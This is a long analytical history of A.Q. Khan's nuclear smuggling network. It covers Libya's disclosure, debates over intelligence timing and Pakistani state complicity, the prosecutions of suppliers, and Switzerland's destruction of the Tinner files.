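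The two men met alone in Musharraf's hotel suite. Tenet told Musharraf that Khan was betraying his country, and that the CIA knew because it had stolen Pakistan's secrets back from Khan. He laid out a drawing of the P-1, which he said Khan had sold to Iran, then one of the P-2 and plans of a uranium processing plant sold to Libya. Markings on the drawings showed that they belonged in a vault in Islamabad. Tenet had chosen his argument well, because many Pakistanis would have forgiven Khan for helping other countries get the bomb, but selling Pakistan's own secrets for money looked like treason.

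Tenet recalled that Musharraf showed no emotion, asked a few questions and said he would take care of it. Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), based on an interview with Lawler, gives a more dramatic version, with a headline in which Musharraf threatens to kill Khan. Tenet was in the room, so his account carries more weight on this point. US Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage brought further evidence to Islamabad on 6 October.

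In February 2004 Musharraf told The New York Times that Washington had given him no evidence until October 2003. This conflicts with the New York meeting, which he later described in his memoir as one of the most embarrassing moments of his presidency. According to Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, the State Department said at the time that it had been passing information to Pakistan for years. How much the Pakistani government had known by then is a separate question.

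Musharraf had promised Tenet he would act, but he made no public move against Khan that autumn. Pakistan conducted a two-month investigation only after Iran and Libya had begun to talk, according to Squassoni in *Closing Pandora's Box*. On 4 February 2004 Khan apologised to the nation on television. He said that the activities under investigation had taken place at his behest, and insisted that no government official had ever authorised them.

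Musharraf pardoned Khan the next day and did not mention confiscating his profits. Khan was put under house arrest. A trial would have been dangerous for Musharraf, because Khan was a national hero and might have named generals on the witness stand. The pardon spared the army that risk, but it meant that outside investigators got a short public statement instead of testimony under cross-examination.

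The American response was mild. When asked about the pardon, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said he did not think it was for the United States to sit in judgment. Pakistan was an ally against al-Qaeda, and the United States was offering it a $3 billion aid package over five years. In March, Washington named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, which made military cooperation easier. Squassoni argued that the United States should at least have made the aid conditional on full access to Khan.

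### What exposed the network

Bush administration officials gave the seizure most of the credit for Libya's decision. The timing strongly supports this view, since Libya had talked for six months without letting anyone in, then admitted experts about two weeks after the ship reached Taranto. The US commission's *Case Study* called the operation a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes to scrutiny.

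But Libya had reasons to come forward even before it lost the shipment. Qadhafi had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s, chiefly because he wanted investment and an end to sanctions. His nuclear programme was also going badly, which the commission thought may have influenced him. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told The Washington Times (2004) that Qadhafi decided to come clean because Bush had made it clear that being a rogue state was dangerous.

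Libya made its approach as the invasion of Iraq began, so the threat of force may have affected the timing, although Libya had already wanted better relations for several years. American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December. Joseph, who led the American side in London, sensed that this weighed on the Libyans there. But Libya had already made its main admissions to the visiting experts by the 12th, so the capture can explain only the last concessions, which were on the wording of the statement.

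Libya was already negotiating when the BBC China was seized, and it was still hiding things three weeks later. The seizure made a half-disclosure much harder to sustain and probably brought the end forward by months. The Americans' discretion in handling it may also have helped, since Saif Qadhafi later said it convinced his father that they did not mean to humiliate him.

The inquiry in Iran was a separate threat to Khan. An Iranian opposition group had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors were soon asking where the centrifuges came from. The inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran needed to explain, and in October 2003 it acknowledged using foreign suppliers. Squassoni concludes that Khan's clients brought about his downfall. Khan apparently saw the danger, as he had reportedly written to the Iranians asking them to demolish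 certain sites and tell inspectors that their Pakistani contacts had died.

Iran's disclosures would probably have led inspectors to Pakistan without Libya's help, because they had recognised the design. But Iran gave up information slowly and hid its P-2 drawings until January 2004. Libya's cooperation was quicker and far more damaging, since it included the machines, the payment details and the bomb design. When Khan confessed, he said the investigation had followed disclosures "by some countries to international agencies", which Squassoni takes to mean Iran and Libya.

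The CIA and MI6 had already infiltrated the network before these events. In late 2003, other people obtained the evidence too. Musharraf seems to have kept a private American briefing to himself for months, but he could not do the same with files that two governments had given to the IAEA.

### Whether the agencies waited too long

Tenet defended the delay in his memoir. He wrote that removing only the visible part of a nuclear smuggling network lets it grow back, though the natural instinct is to act on the first sign of smuggling. Acting early can also reveal a source. A former intelligence officer told the Los Angeles Times that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, might have lost a collection system worth millions of dollars because of a single disclosure.

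Officials also had to decide what to do about Khan himself. Richard Falkenrath, who worked on the National Security Council staff in 2001, recalled them asking what Pakistan would tolerate. After the attacks of 11 September that year, they were even less willing to risk Pakistan's cooperation. Wolf thought the result justified the patience and called the case a textbook example of a government doing things right.

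Einhorn remembered the same debate but said the United States could have stopped the network, as it then knew it, "at any time". George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace could not see what waiting had gained, given what Iran had received and how little anyone knew about North Korea. Collins and Frantz go further in *Fallout*, arguing that the CIA had looked away for more than 25 years, so the takedown came too late.

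The two sides are partly talking about different periods. In the 1980s and 1990s the agencies had only fragments of intelligence, and other priorities explain their inaction better than any plan to dismantle the whole network. Iran made most of its purchases in those years. Tenet's argument applies best to the period from 2000, when the agencies had good sources and knew more about Libya than about any other customer.

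The hardware Libya received during that period did little damage because nobody could make the rotors and Libya gave everything up. If Lawler's team sabotaged some of the equipment, as Rediff reports, the risk was even lower. An agency watching the network can let one shipment through and seize the next, and delivered machines can still be found and removed.

Surveillance could not make it safe to leave a bomb design in Khan's hands, though Tobey writes that the CIA tried to watch him so closely that he could pose little danger. Libya received the warhead documents in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had identified Khan's network and suspected that Libya was a customer. Wolf was not sure whether the agencies knew of this sale before Libya disclosed it. Recovering Libya's papers did nothing about any other copies. Two weapons specialists who examined the papers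 told the Los Angeles Times that they were an excellent starting point for building a bomb, so any sabotage had little effect.

Waiting also became less useful in the summer of 2002, when the network's members realised they were under surveillance and began shredding papers and deleting emails. Investigators told the Los Angeles Times that the lost records made it harder to learn whether there had been other customers, which was one of the main things the agencies had been waiting to find out. By that summer the agencies knew about Dubai, Tahir and the Malaysian factory, which had not yet sent its first parts.

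The first consignment left in December 2002. If the agencies had seized it, they would have had physical proof ten months earlier. But Libya had not yet offered to talk, and Musharraf might have accepted an explanation that blamed the middlemen and left Khan alone.

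## What the Pakistani state knew and could have stopped

Khan cleared the government in his televised confession. Shortly before, he had told investigators that three army chiefs had approved his sales, and in 2008 he blamed the army again. Outsiders could never question him in person, so the dispute over what the state knew depends on how it ran his laboratory, what its own inquiries found, and a few documents Khan released himself.

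### How Pakistan governed KRL

The most detailed account is *Nuclear Black Markets*, a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). The blogger Muhammad Tahir (2009) reposted its chapters on the sales and the investigation, the first under the title *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*. Much of the account comes from Pakistani officials, who had reasons to blame Khan.

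Khan answered to Pakistan's leader from the start. In Arab News' *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, he recalled that Bhutto appointed a board of three senior officials to help the enrichment project along. The board's job was to solve problems, and no one was responsible for regulating the laboratory.

After the army overthrew Bhutto in 1977, Khan reported to General Zia ul-Haq. After Zia died in 1988, Khan reported to the new president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan (no relation), who had sat on Bhutto's board. The army chief, General Abdul Waheed, took over in 1993 and had an office at army headquarters coordinate the nuclear programme. KRL was supposed to report to this office, so the army was formally in charge of the laboratory during Khan's later sales. But according to the IISS, the office's staff had no legal authority to audit KRL or question its activities.

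The Atomic Energy Commission, under Munir Khan, worked on plutonium and on bombs, and its relations with KRL were terrible. *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) describes how Zia played Munir Khan and A.Q. Khan against each other. KRL paid at least 20 journalists to disparage the commission. Both organizations wanted to conduct Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998. A.Q. Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister that the commission's team were "carpenters and blacksmiths", but the army chief gave the commission the job.

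Munir Khan's commission competed with A.Q. Khan and had inside knowledge of his work, so it could have been a useful check on him. Zia encouraged Munir Khan to report on him, and the commission repeatedly warned the government. Some of its younger scientists, on loan to KRL, also said that A.Q. Khan would embarrass the country unless someone examined his accounts and his dealings abroad. Officials attributed these warnings to jealousy. The commission did have reason to be jealous, because government auditors regularly checked its books but not KRL's.

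### What a shipment had to get past

Sending used P-1s abroad meant taking them out of KRL's stores, getting them past the guards, clearing them for export and finding a ship or plane. Khan controlled or could influence every step.

No published account mentions anyone from outside KRL counting its centrifuges. The machines that Khan sold from stock were retired P-1s, so losing them did not slow Pakistan's own programme, and nobody inside had a reason to ask where they had gone. Musharraf boasted on CNN that the army could account for "even a bolt of a rifle". When the interviewer asked how nuclear technology had then left the country, he replied that it was "in computers, on paper and in the minds of people", as Clary recounts. That is a fair point about drawings, but it does not explain how anyone lost track of complete centrifuges and parts for hundreds more.

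All security staff at KRL reported to Khan, and their task was to keep foreign spies out. The army chose the officers, but most had retired or were about to, and they could expect money and privileges as long as Khan found them useful. According to Clary, four agencies screened new recruits to the nuclear establishment, but top officials were vetted only by their own organisations. Khan in effect vouched for himself and his closest deputies. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, cites a report that Khan used KRL's head of security, Brigadier Iqbal Tajwar, to help ship centrifuge components to Iran in 1994 and 1995.

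KRL had import and export privileges that no other Pakistani organisation had, and only the president could question what was in Khan's cargoes. Customs officers had also let through secret arms shipments for the Afghan war throughout the 1980s, and KRL had brought in some of its own equipment under that cover. Nobody checked Khan's foreign travel for more than two decades, and his itinerary was a state secret.

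ISI, Pakistan's main spy agency, was best placed to notice Khan's sales. Pakistani officials told the IISS that the agency's orders were to protect the nuclear programme from foreign espionage and did not include investigating the sales.

These arrangements made sense for a laboratory that had to break other countries' export laws to get its parts. A customs officer who opened Khan's crates might have exposed Pakistan's own purchases. But the government never added checks once the plant was running and Khan had machines to sell.

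### Investigations that stopped short

In 1989 the head of ISI told President Ishaq Khan that A.Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president warned A.Q. Khan to be careful and to stay clear of ISI. The president may have condoned the sales, or he may have wanted to protect the purchases that Pakistan still needed. The same businessmen in Dubai handled both, so it would have been hard to investigate the sales without endangering the purchases.

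General Jehangir Karamat, the army chief, ordered an audit of both laboratories in 1996. It was the first such inquiry into KRL. Khan and his supporters resisted it, and the politicians soon let it drop. Two years later Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, under American pressure, ordered another. ISI produced hundreds of pages on Khan's property and bank accounts, but no action followed.

After President Bill Clinton visited Islamabad in March 2000, Pakistan's intelligence services investigated Khan again. Their secret 120-page report listed $8 million in various accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu. A former case manager at the National Accountability Bureau, Musharraf's new anti-corruption agency, said the bureau lacked the political power to indict a national hero. A trial could also have exposed other officials.

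These inquiries were mostly about money, so they could show that Khan was corrupt but not what he had sold. Comparing the machines KRL had built or bought with those it still had would have been a more direct test, but it would have required an inspector whom Khan could not turn away.

In the autumn of 2000, ISI reported that Khan was arranging a secret flight with "refuelling stops both ways" in Zahedan, an Iranian city known for smuggling. By then Khan needed formal approval for foreign trips, and he refused to discuss this one. Musharraf removed Khan from KRL in March 2001. He did so by declining to renew Khan's contract, according to *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack 2012). Khan became an adviser with the rank of federal minister. He kept loyal subordinates at the laboratory, and several of its senior staff travelled with him to Africa in 2002.

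Khan's removal makes it hard to believe that Musharraf learned of the problem only in 2003. According to Squassoni, Musharraf admitted that he had "forcibly retired" Khan to stop him from passing on more secrets. Official accounts of Khan's nuclear dealings with North Korea also conflict. Lieutenant General Kidwai said that senior commanders knew nothing about them until 2000. But Musharraf wrote in his memoir that he had questioned Khan in 1999 about a report that North Korean experts were getting secret briefings on centrifuges at KRL. Khan denied it, and Musharraf took no further action.

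Mishra argues that if Musharraf had been warned by 2000, he is responsible for what Khan did afterwards, including the delivery of weapon documents to Libya in late 2001 or early 2002. That seems right as a charge of negligence, because Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory but left him free to travel and run his business from Dubai.

### Rogue, tolerated or sanctioned

Clary wrote in 2004 that the evidence was "indeterminate". A year later, he argued in his thesis, quoted in Dawn, that nobody had proved the state knew of the transfers and that Khan was "largely a free actor". He reasoned that the dangers to Pakistan were "too great, the benefits too small", and that the bank accounts belonged to Khan and his associates. The Institute for Science and International Security similarly called the network "essentially a criminal operation", in a passage also quoted by Dawn, but added that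 investigators had not yet established how much officials knew.

The IISS thought that Khan made most of his deals on his own initiative, but that Pakistani leaders ignored them, went along with them and possibly helped with some. Dawn reported that the institute's director, John Chipman, described Khan as both a government representative and an independent businessman, to degrees that varied from deal to deal. Khan acted most like a government representative when he bought for Pakistan and most like an independent businessman when he sold to Libya.

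Mishra, writing for an Indian defence institute, found it "inconceivable" that Khan could have moved nuclear cargo without official approval, arguing that the army guarded the sites and most likely controlled the transport. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister twice between 1988 and 1996, also said she did not believe Khan had acted alone. Both had an interest in blaming the army, which was India's adversary and Bhutto's rival. Mishra's argument also assumes that the army commanded the guards, who in fact reported to Khan.

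Libya fits the rogue explanation best. Clary could think of no strategic reason for Pakistan to arm Libya, and the $50 million to $100 million Libya was then thought to have paid seemed too little for the risk. Most of the Libyan parts never passed through Pakistan, so the network did not need the army's help to move them.

The evidence of official involvement is stronger for Iran. Pakistan and Iran signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in the 1980s. Zia's aides said he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial. General Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted an alliance with Iran against American influence. Two American officials said he threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies authorising any transfer.

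By several accounts, Beg's successor agreed in 1991 to trade weapons technology for Iranian oil, and Pakistan's president and prime minister then told Iran that they would not carry out the deal. If this is true, senior officers were willing to sell and the civilian leadership stopped them at least once. But the IISS found no evidence that anyone gave Khan a clear order. Clary points out that the sales began in 1987, before Beg was army chief, and resumed in the mid-1990s, after he had left the post.

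### Missiles from North Korea

The theory that Khan acted as a rogue is hardest to defend in the case of North Korea, because the Pakistani state was itself buying missiles there under a secret deal between the two governments. Pakistan wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead deep into India. In November 1995 it apparently agreed to buy between 12 and 25 No-dong missiles, and KRL developed its own version, the Ghauri, from them. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean defector, said the two countries agreed in the summer of 1996 to swap missiles for enrichment technology.

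Pakistan's finances made a swap plausible. In 1996 its foreign currency reserves would have covered only three weeks of imports. Successive governments have insisted that they paid $210 million in cash for the missiles and the technology to make them, but no outsider has confirmed the payment. That works out to $8.4 million per missile if there were 25, or $17.5 million if there were 12. The IISS cites a price of about $6 million for North Korea's longer-range Taepo-dong. If the $210 million is genuine, it was enough to pay for the missiles without adding centrifuges. Pakistan could have afforded it with a defence budget of around $3 billion a year.

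Clary also objected that by 1997, when the swap supposedly happened, Pakistan already had better solid-fuelled missiles from China. But those belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission's side of the programme, and Khan wanted a missile of his own. He tested the Ghauri in April 1998, a year before the commission could match it. He therefore had a personal reason to offer North Korea centrifuges in exchange for faster deliveries, even if the government had paid in full. Quartz's *For Islam and against America* similarly separates the state's missile purchase from later nuclear help, which Khan probably gave on his own.

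The IISS noticed that no evidence had emerged of North Korea paying Khan for the centrifuges. Pakistani investigators would have been glad to publish such evidence, because it would have helped to clear the government, so its absence supports the idea that the centrifuges were swapped for missiles. Pollack reports that Khan later admitted sending centrifuges as part payment for missiles that KRL received. His admission, if true, would confirm the swap but not show who approved it.

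Satellite pictures showed Pakistani military transport planes in Pyongyang, and such planes probably carried some of the centrifuges. Pakistan was also collecting missiles, artillery and other conventional arms there, so a crew could have carried Khan's crates without knowing what was in them.

In 2000, after an American tip, ISI searched a plane that KRL had chartered to fly to North Korea and found nothing. CBS News' *Khan* recounts that, according to Musharraf, someone had warned Khan's people and they never loaded the cargo. If the army had been running the trade, it would have had no need to raid the shipment, unless it wanted to appear cooperative to the Americans. The leak suggests that Khan had allies among the people who were supposed to watch him. The IISS adds that an unannounced search would hardly have been necessary if someone had been inspecting such cargo routinely.

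Khan contradicted this in 2008. He told the Associated Press that no flight could leave without clearance from ISI and the army's nuclear security agency, whose men "used to be there at the airport, not me". Dawn reported that he said on Pakistani television later the same day that Musharraf had already revealed the secret in his memoir.

### The letter about bribes

In 2011 The Washington Post published a letter that Khan had passed to the British journalist Simon Henderson. It is dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, who managed North Korea's arms trade. The letter, quoted in The National's *North Korea bribed Pakistani generals for nuclear bomb secrets, says top scientist*, refers to $3 million already paid to one Pakistani military official and $500,000 and jewellery given to another. Jon asks Khan to hand over "the agreed documents, components" for the return flight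 of a plane bringing missile parts.

The officers named were Karamat and Lieutenant General Zulfiqar Khan. Both called the letter false, and a Pakistani official pointed to its missing letterhead and seal. American government experts thought the signature looked authentic and found the contents consistent with what they knew. Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of A.Q. Khan, had received other North Korean letters without a letterhead. He had also heard similar stories from senior Pakistanis about payments. An earlier American inquiry into the alleged corruption had ended without a conclusion.

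Khan had a motive to forge such a letter, because it supports his claim that generals were involved. But in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011), an unnamed specialist noticed details that do not help him. The letter shows Khan dealing with the North Koreans and arranging shipments, although he had been blaming foreign suppliers. It also accuses ISI of interfering, and even of trying to kill North Korea's representative in Pakistan and shooting his wife by mistake. ISI would have had little reason to do these things if the army had been running the sale.

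If the letter is genuine, it is stronger evidence of bribery than of state policy. A government selling its technology would collect the money itself and would be unlikely to ask for part of it in gems. The specialist also interpreted the exchange of cargoes as barter, possibly for the missile factory that North Korea helped set up in Pakistan, even if Pakistan had paid cash for the missiles themselves.

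Khan had made the same accusation in a letter to his wife dated 10 December 2003, before his arrest. He wrote that a general had taken $3 million from North Korea through him and then told him to supply "some drawings and machines", and that he had helped Iran at another general's request. So he did not invent the story in 2011, but the letter is not independent evidence for it, because he wrote it as a defence in case the government turned on him.

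Khan is an unreliable witness. When Musharraf confronted him in February 2004, he blamed the sales to Iran on two of Benazir Bhutto's aides, both dead. Musharraf then produced letters that ISI had intercepted, in which Khan had recommended the same tactic to the Iranians. Khan's televised confession is no more reliable. He needed a pardon when he gave it, and he later said that officials had thrust the text into his hands.

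Some senior officers probably knew that Khan was giving North Korea nuclear help, since they were so closely involved in the missile trade. There is no proof that the government decided to sell centrifuges. Senior officers probably knew less about Khan's help to Iran, and there is little sign that they knew about his help to Libya before 2001.

### The reforms and their record

After its nuclear tests in 1998, Pakistan no longer had to pretend that it had no weapons programme, which made formal oversight easier. The army created the Strategic Plans Division in 1999 to manage the arsenal and the laboratories. The division sits under the National Command Authority, the country's highest body for nuclear decisions. Khan now had to ask before he travelled or did business abroad, and ISI, which had once protected his purchasing, began to watch the laboratories for the division.

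The reforms made it possible to remove Khan from KRL, but they did not stop his trade. The National Command Authority dismissed him as an adviser only on 31 January 2004, after Libya had exposed him and the American secretary of state had telephoned Musharraf. At the time, Pakistan had no export control law under which to try him. Squassoni also pointed out that Pakistan's export regulations exempted agencies of the defence ministry, the organisations most likely to have something to export.

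By 2015 Pakistan had nuclear legislation and an independent regulator, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS 2015). But the programme is so secret that the institute could find no specific information on how Pakistan governs its uranium. Outsiders can read that several agencies vet the staff, but they cannot see how often anyone fails or whether directors now face the same checks as their employees. After Musharraf imposed martial law in 2007, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that assurances from generals could not replace courts, parliamentary oversight, whistleblowers and a free press.

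It is encouraging that no later sale like Khan's has come to light, but he sold centrifuge technology for 16 years before he was exposed. Pakistan has also kept buying equipment in secret for its own programme. An Israeli arms dealer, Asher Karni, pleaded guilty in 2004 to sending American equipment there, including switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* reports that government sources told the institute in 2015 that Pakistan was receiving special equipment to extend the centrifuge programme at Kahuta. Khan's export business grew out of this kind of purchasing, so the state still employs people with the skills and contacts to repeat it.

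*Pakistan Nuclear Risks* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a critical report, states that a 2025 constitutional amendment gave nuclear authority to a single military officer, the Chief of Defence Forces. A clear chain of command could help, since Khan exploited the rivalry between president, prime minister and army in the 1990s. But he also thrived under Zia, who held all the authority himself and wanted results.

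### Why the answer matters

If Khan was a rogue insider, Pakistan could have stopped him with ordinary internal controls. It could have had someone outside KRL count the machines, made the guards report to someone other than Khan, and barred him from clearing his own cargo. If the state was complicit, these controls would have been useless, because the people running them would have been party to the sales. Other governments would then have had to rely on sanctions, inspections and intercepting shipments.

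The choice also mattered legally, because American law restricts aid to countries that supply enrichment technology. In March 2003 the State Department told Congress that the facts about Pakistan and North Korea did not warrant sanctions. Blaming Khan alone allowed Washington to keep supporting an ally it needed against al-Qaeda, and gave Musharraf little reason to look further into the army's role.

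Pakistan's failure lay somewhere between these cases. Officials had the power to investigate Khan and several times began to, but they stopped when their inquiries threatened the weapons programme, a popular hero or perhaps themselves. Better internal rules would have helped only if someone independent could check that officials were applying them. Squassoni also wanted American aid tied to stronger export controls and personnel checks, and proposed bringing Pakistan into a treaty that would open its enrichment plants to international inspectors. Pakistan has never let inspectors into those plants.

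## After 2004: prosecutions and the electronic design files

Pakistan never tried Khan, which left the courts of other countries to deal with his suppliers. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS dossier, told Congress in June 2007 that only a handful of the 40 or so people publicly named as Khan's associates were in prison (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart*, 2007).

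### What happened to the intermediaries

South African police recovered a large amount of physical evidence, partly by luck. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that when they first inquired at Johan Meyer's company, Tradefin, they found only the record of a single lathe. Gerhard Wisser became frightened and urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings, but Meyer regarded the plant as a work of art and kept everything. On 1 September 2004 the police raided the factory and found 200 tons of equipment packed in 11 shipping containers, along with five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs. Meyer then gave evidence against Wisser and Daniel Geiges.

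Most of the outcomes below come from Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. The Tinners' sentences come from a 2012 AFP report in The Express Tribune, and Meyer's deal from the Los Angeles Times.

| Person | Country | Legal outcome | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Pleaded guilty; 24 months, suspended | 5 months before trial |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Pleaded guilty; 50 months | Served before trial |
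| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Pleaded guilty; 41 months | Served before trial |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years | 2 years, half of it in Switzerland awaiting extradition |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Prison terms of up to 18 years, replaced in practice by 5 years of conditional imprisonment | Mostly house arrest |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Charges dropped in return for evidence | No sentence |
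| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | No charge | 4 years under an internal security law |
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardon | Several years of house arrest |

Albright and Rietz put Marco's sentence at 2.4 years, probably a slip, since 41 months is 3.4 years.

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. Prosecutors never charged Peter Griffin, the directors of SCOPE in Malaysia, or many of the subcontractors who made and moved the goods. A case in Turkey was still open in 2012, but few people expected it to reach court.

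The time each man spent in custody had little to do with his importance in the network. Urs and Marco Tinner had helped the CIA against Khan, yet they spent longer in prison than Lerch. Their father, whom the Swiss judges considered the ringleader, spent five months in prison. Tahir, who coordinated the whole Libyan order, was held for four years without trial.

### Why the penalties were light

In some of the countries Khan used, his suppliers had broken no law. Where they had, Fitzpatrick said, most governments did not regard export offences as serious crimes. Prosecutors often had to prove that a supplier knew what ordinary-looking goods were for, and the network had given its suppliers cover stories. Wisser and Geiges at first said they thought they were building a water purification plant. A South African magistrate found that this lacked "the ring of truth", but suppliers of simpler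 parts could make such a claim more convincingly.

The evidence was also scattered. The lathe in the South African case had come from Dubai in late 2000 and gone back there a year later, and American officials eventually found it in Libya. South African prosecutors needed help from several governments to prove what had happened to that one machine. Wisser's commission went into accounts in Zurich, Dubai and Liechtenstein, and Tahir, who had arranged the payments, was detained in Malaysia.

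Intelligence agencies knew more than the prosecutors, but they were still protecting their sources. An intercepted call that convinces a minister may also fail as evidence in court. In Switzerland, the United States even tried to stop the case.

Khan could have filled many of the gaps, but Pakistan still kept outside investigators away from him. At the 2007 hearing the subcommittee chairman, Gary Ackerman, complained that the Bush administration had repeatedly refused to press for direct access.

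### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It requires every UN member to prohibit private persons and groups from making, acquiring, possessing or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or from helping others to do so. Members must also control exports of related materials, equipment and technology. These requirements apply to Pakistan too, although it had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution did little for the cases already under way, because the suppliers had done their work before it required governments to pass these laws.

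Fitzpatrick welcomed the resolution because it made states responsible for what left their borders. But he told Congress that in the three years since, follow-through had been "feeble, to the point of negligence". The resolution set no common list of controlled goods and assigned nobody to verify compliance. Many countries still exempted goods in transit or in free trade zones from their catch-all rules, and Khan had used Dubai to move goods this way. Too few countries controlled "intangible" trade, which includes sending a design by email.

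The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without a state's lawful authority. A dealer with his government's permission falls outside that definition, so a new case like Khan's could begin with the same dispute over who had authorised the dealer.

### The designs on the network's computers

In September 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the sensitive information from the network existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". Such files can be emailed without passing through customs. The IAEA was most disturbed by the electronic information on weapon design. Members of the network had access to substantial information on making a nuclear weapon, some of it on their computers. Some of their documents were more up to date than a related one found in Iran, so the network had improved its collection since its early dealings.

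The IAEA did not report that anyone had bought the newer documents, but an Associated Press story in Arab News said the network had passed much of its material to customers electronically. The story also quoted an unnamed diplomat as saying the IAEA had known since 2005 that the network was trying to sell a sophisticated weapon design in electronic form. The diplomat's account fits the agency's findings, but no published document confirms it.

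The best-known files belonged to the Tinners. The CIA copied them before any police force had them, according to Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019), which draws on Collins and Frantz's book and on interviews with people involved. Shortly after midnight on 21 June 2003, five CIA officers entered Marco Tinner's house in the Swiss village of Jenins while a sixth kept watch. Other officers kept Tinner busy at a hotel in Liechtenstein. In two hours the team copied everything on his computers, including weapon plans and the family's correspondence with Khan.

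The newspaper presents the break-in as a way to pressure the Tinners into cooperating, but their $1 million contract with a CIA front company is dated 18 June, three days before the break-in. If both dates are right, the CIA was checking on people it had just hired.

Swiss prosecutors opened their case in October 2004 and seized the family's papers and computers. IAEA experts assisting the investigation found weapon plans in the material. Inside Story reported that Pascal Couchepin, then Switzerland's president, later said the material included a Pakistani bomb design. The collection totaled about 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. Much of it, such as the family's emails and accounts, was of no use to a bomb maker. Nobody has published how many of the files concerned weapons.

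### Why Switzerland destroyed the evidence

The Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, learned of the weapon plans from the Americans. In Washington on 12 July 2006, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales asked him to drop the case against the Tinners and hand over the files, Neue Zürcher Zeitung reports. A trial might have exposed the family's work for the CIA. In August 2007 Condoleezza Rice telephoned the Swiss foreign minister and warned that a public trial would damage relations. She added that Switzerland had for years ignored American warnings about the Tinners' trade. Swiss officials found a note from March 1979 in their archives that supported her claim.

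Later that month the Federal Council, the seven ministers who jointly govern Switzerland, refused to let prosecutors pursue the CIA officers who had broken into the house. On 14 November it used emergency powers to order the destruction of everything seized from the Tinners, including all copies. Blocher had proposed this as an alternative to giving the files to Washington. Destroying the files would remove the plans and probably end the case against the Tinners.

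Police managers did much of the shredding themselves to limit the number of people involved. Over three days in February 2008, vans took 1.9 tonnes of paper, drives and equipment to an incinerator in Bern, where the CIA's Geneva station chief watched. The last papers were destroyed on 6 June, according to a Federal Supreme Court ruling published by Omnilex, a legal database.

Couchepin had announced the destruction in May. He said the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep such plans and that terrorists might get hold of them, Swissinfo reported. Parliament's Control Delegation (Délégation des Commissions de gestion), which oversees the intelligence services, rejected this defence in *Affaire Tinner* (2009). It found no compelling reason in international law against using the plans as trial evidence. The Federal Council had first considered the danger sixteen months after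 the justice ministry learned of the plans, and there had been no serious security alert in that time. Officials had destroyed the rest of the evidence because nobody had separated it from the weapon plans in time.

As a less drastic option, the United States had suggested placing the plans with a state entitled to own nuclear weapons, on terms that guaranteed Swiss prosecutors access. The Federal Council never discussed the idea.

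The delegation called the destruction disproportionate, and the facts support that judgment. Fear of terrorists could justify destroying the bomb designs but not the bank records. A desire to protect the CIA and relations with Washington explains the wider order much better, though the ministers may also have sincerely feared the designs.

Andreas Müller, the examining magistrate who took over the case in March 2008, also objected, complaining that he had received no warning. Senator Dick Marty told Swissinfo, in *Cabinet comes under fire over nuclear documents*, that the government had probably bowed to American pressure. Khan claimed that the lost papers would have gone "a long way" towards proving his innocence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

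### The copies in the archive

On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor found another set of the documents in his own office's archive. The Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), which contains the delegation's follow-up report, explains how it got there. In 2006 the federal police had copied their final report on the Tinners, with 39 binders of attachments, for their own use. They offered the prosecutors a set too, and someone in the administration accepted. The prosecutors were short of space, so they put the binders in the archive and forgot them.

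The archive had electronic access control and a door alarm, which would have made it hard for an outsider to get in. But nobody had kept a complete record of the copies that officials were looking for. More files had reached two federal courts through the Tinners' appeals. In April 2009 the Federal Criminal Court wrote to the justice ministry about its set and asked whether it should take precautions. The ministry later said that the letter had never arrived.

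An IAEA expert sorted the rediscovered binders and marked 103 pages of weapon plans, or 58 without the duplicates. The Swiss asked the agency to take the sensitive papers, but it refused. It advised that a state without nuclear weapons should not in principle hold such plans, but accepted that a criminal case could be a legitimate reason to keep them if very few people had access. It said the safest course was to destroy them once the case was over.

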